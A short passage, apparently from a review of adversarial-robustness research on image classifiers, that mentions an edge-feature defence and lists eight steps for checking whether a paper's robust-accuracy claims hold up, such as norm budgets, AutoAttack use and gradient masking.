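Other defences combine hand-designed and learned features in a similar way. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2024), for example, combine edge features with convolutional networks and report higher accuracy under FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. A reader can check any such paper in this order:

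1. Find the norm, the budget, the pixel scale and the image size. Convert an ℓ∞ budget to steps of 1/255.
2. Read the row closest to the standard budget before the one that the text highlights.
3. Compare the text with every table, and look for datasets on which the defended network does worse.
4. Note the number of attack steps, restarts and test images, and whether the developers ran AutoAttack.
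5. Follow the gradient from the loss back to the pixels. Wherever a step rounds, sorts or selects values, or uses outside software, look for an explanation of how the attack got through it.
6. Check that the reference network had the same training and differs only in the proposed component.
7. Look up an adversarially trained network for the same dataset and budget, and compare both clean and robust accuracy.
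8. Search for code, weights, later versions and independent attacks.

If a paper gives no explanation for step 5, its robust accuracy may be far too high.
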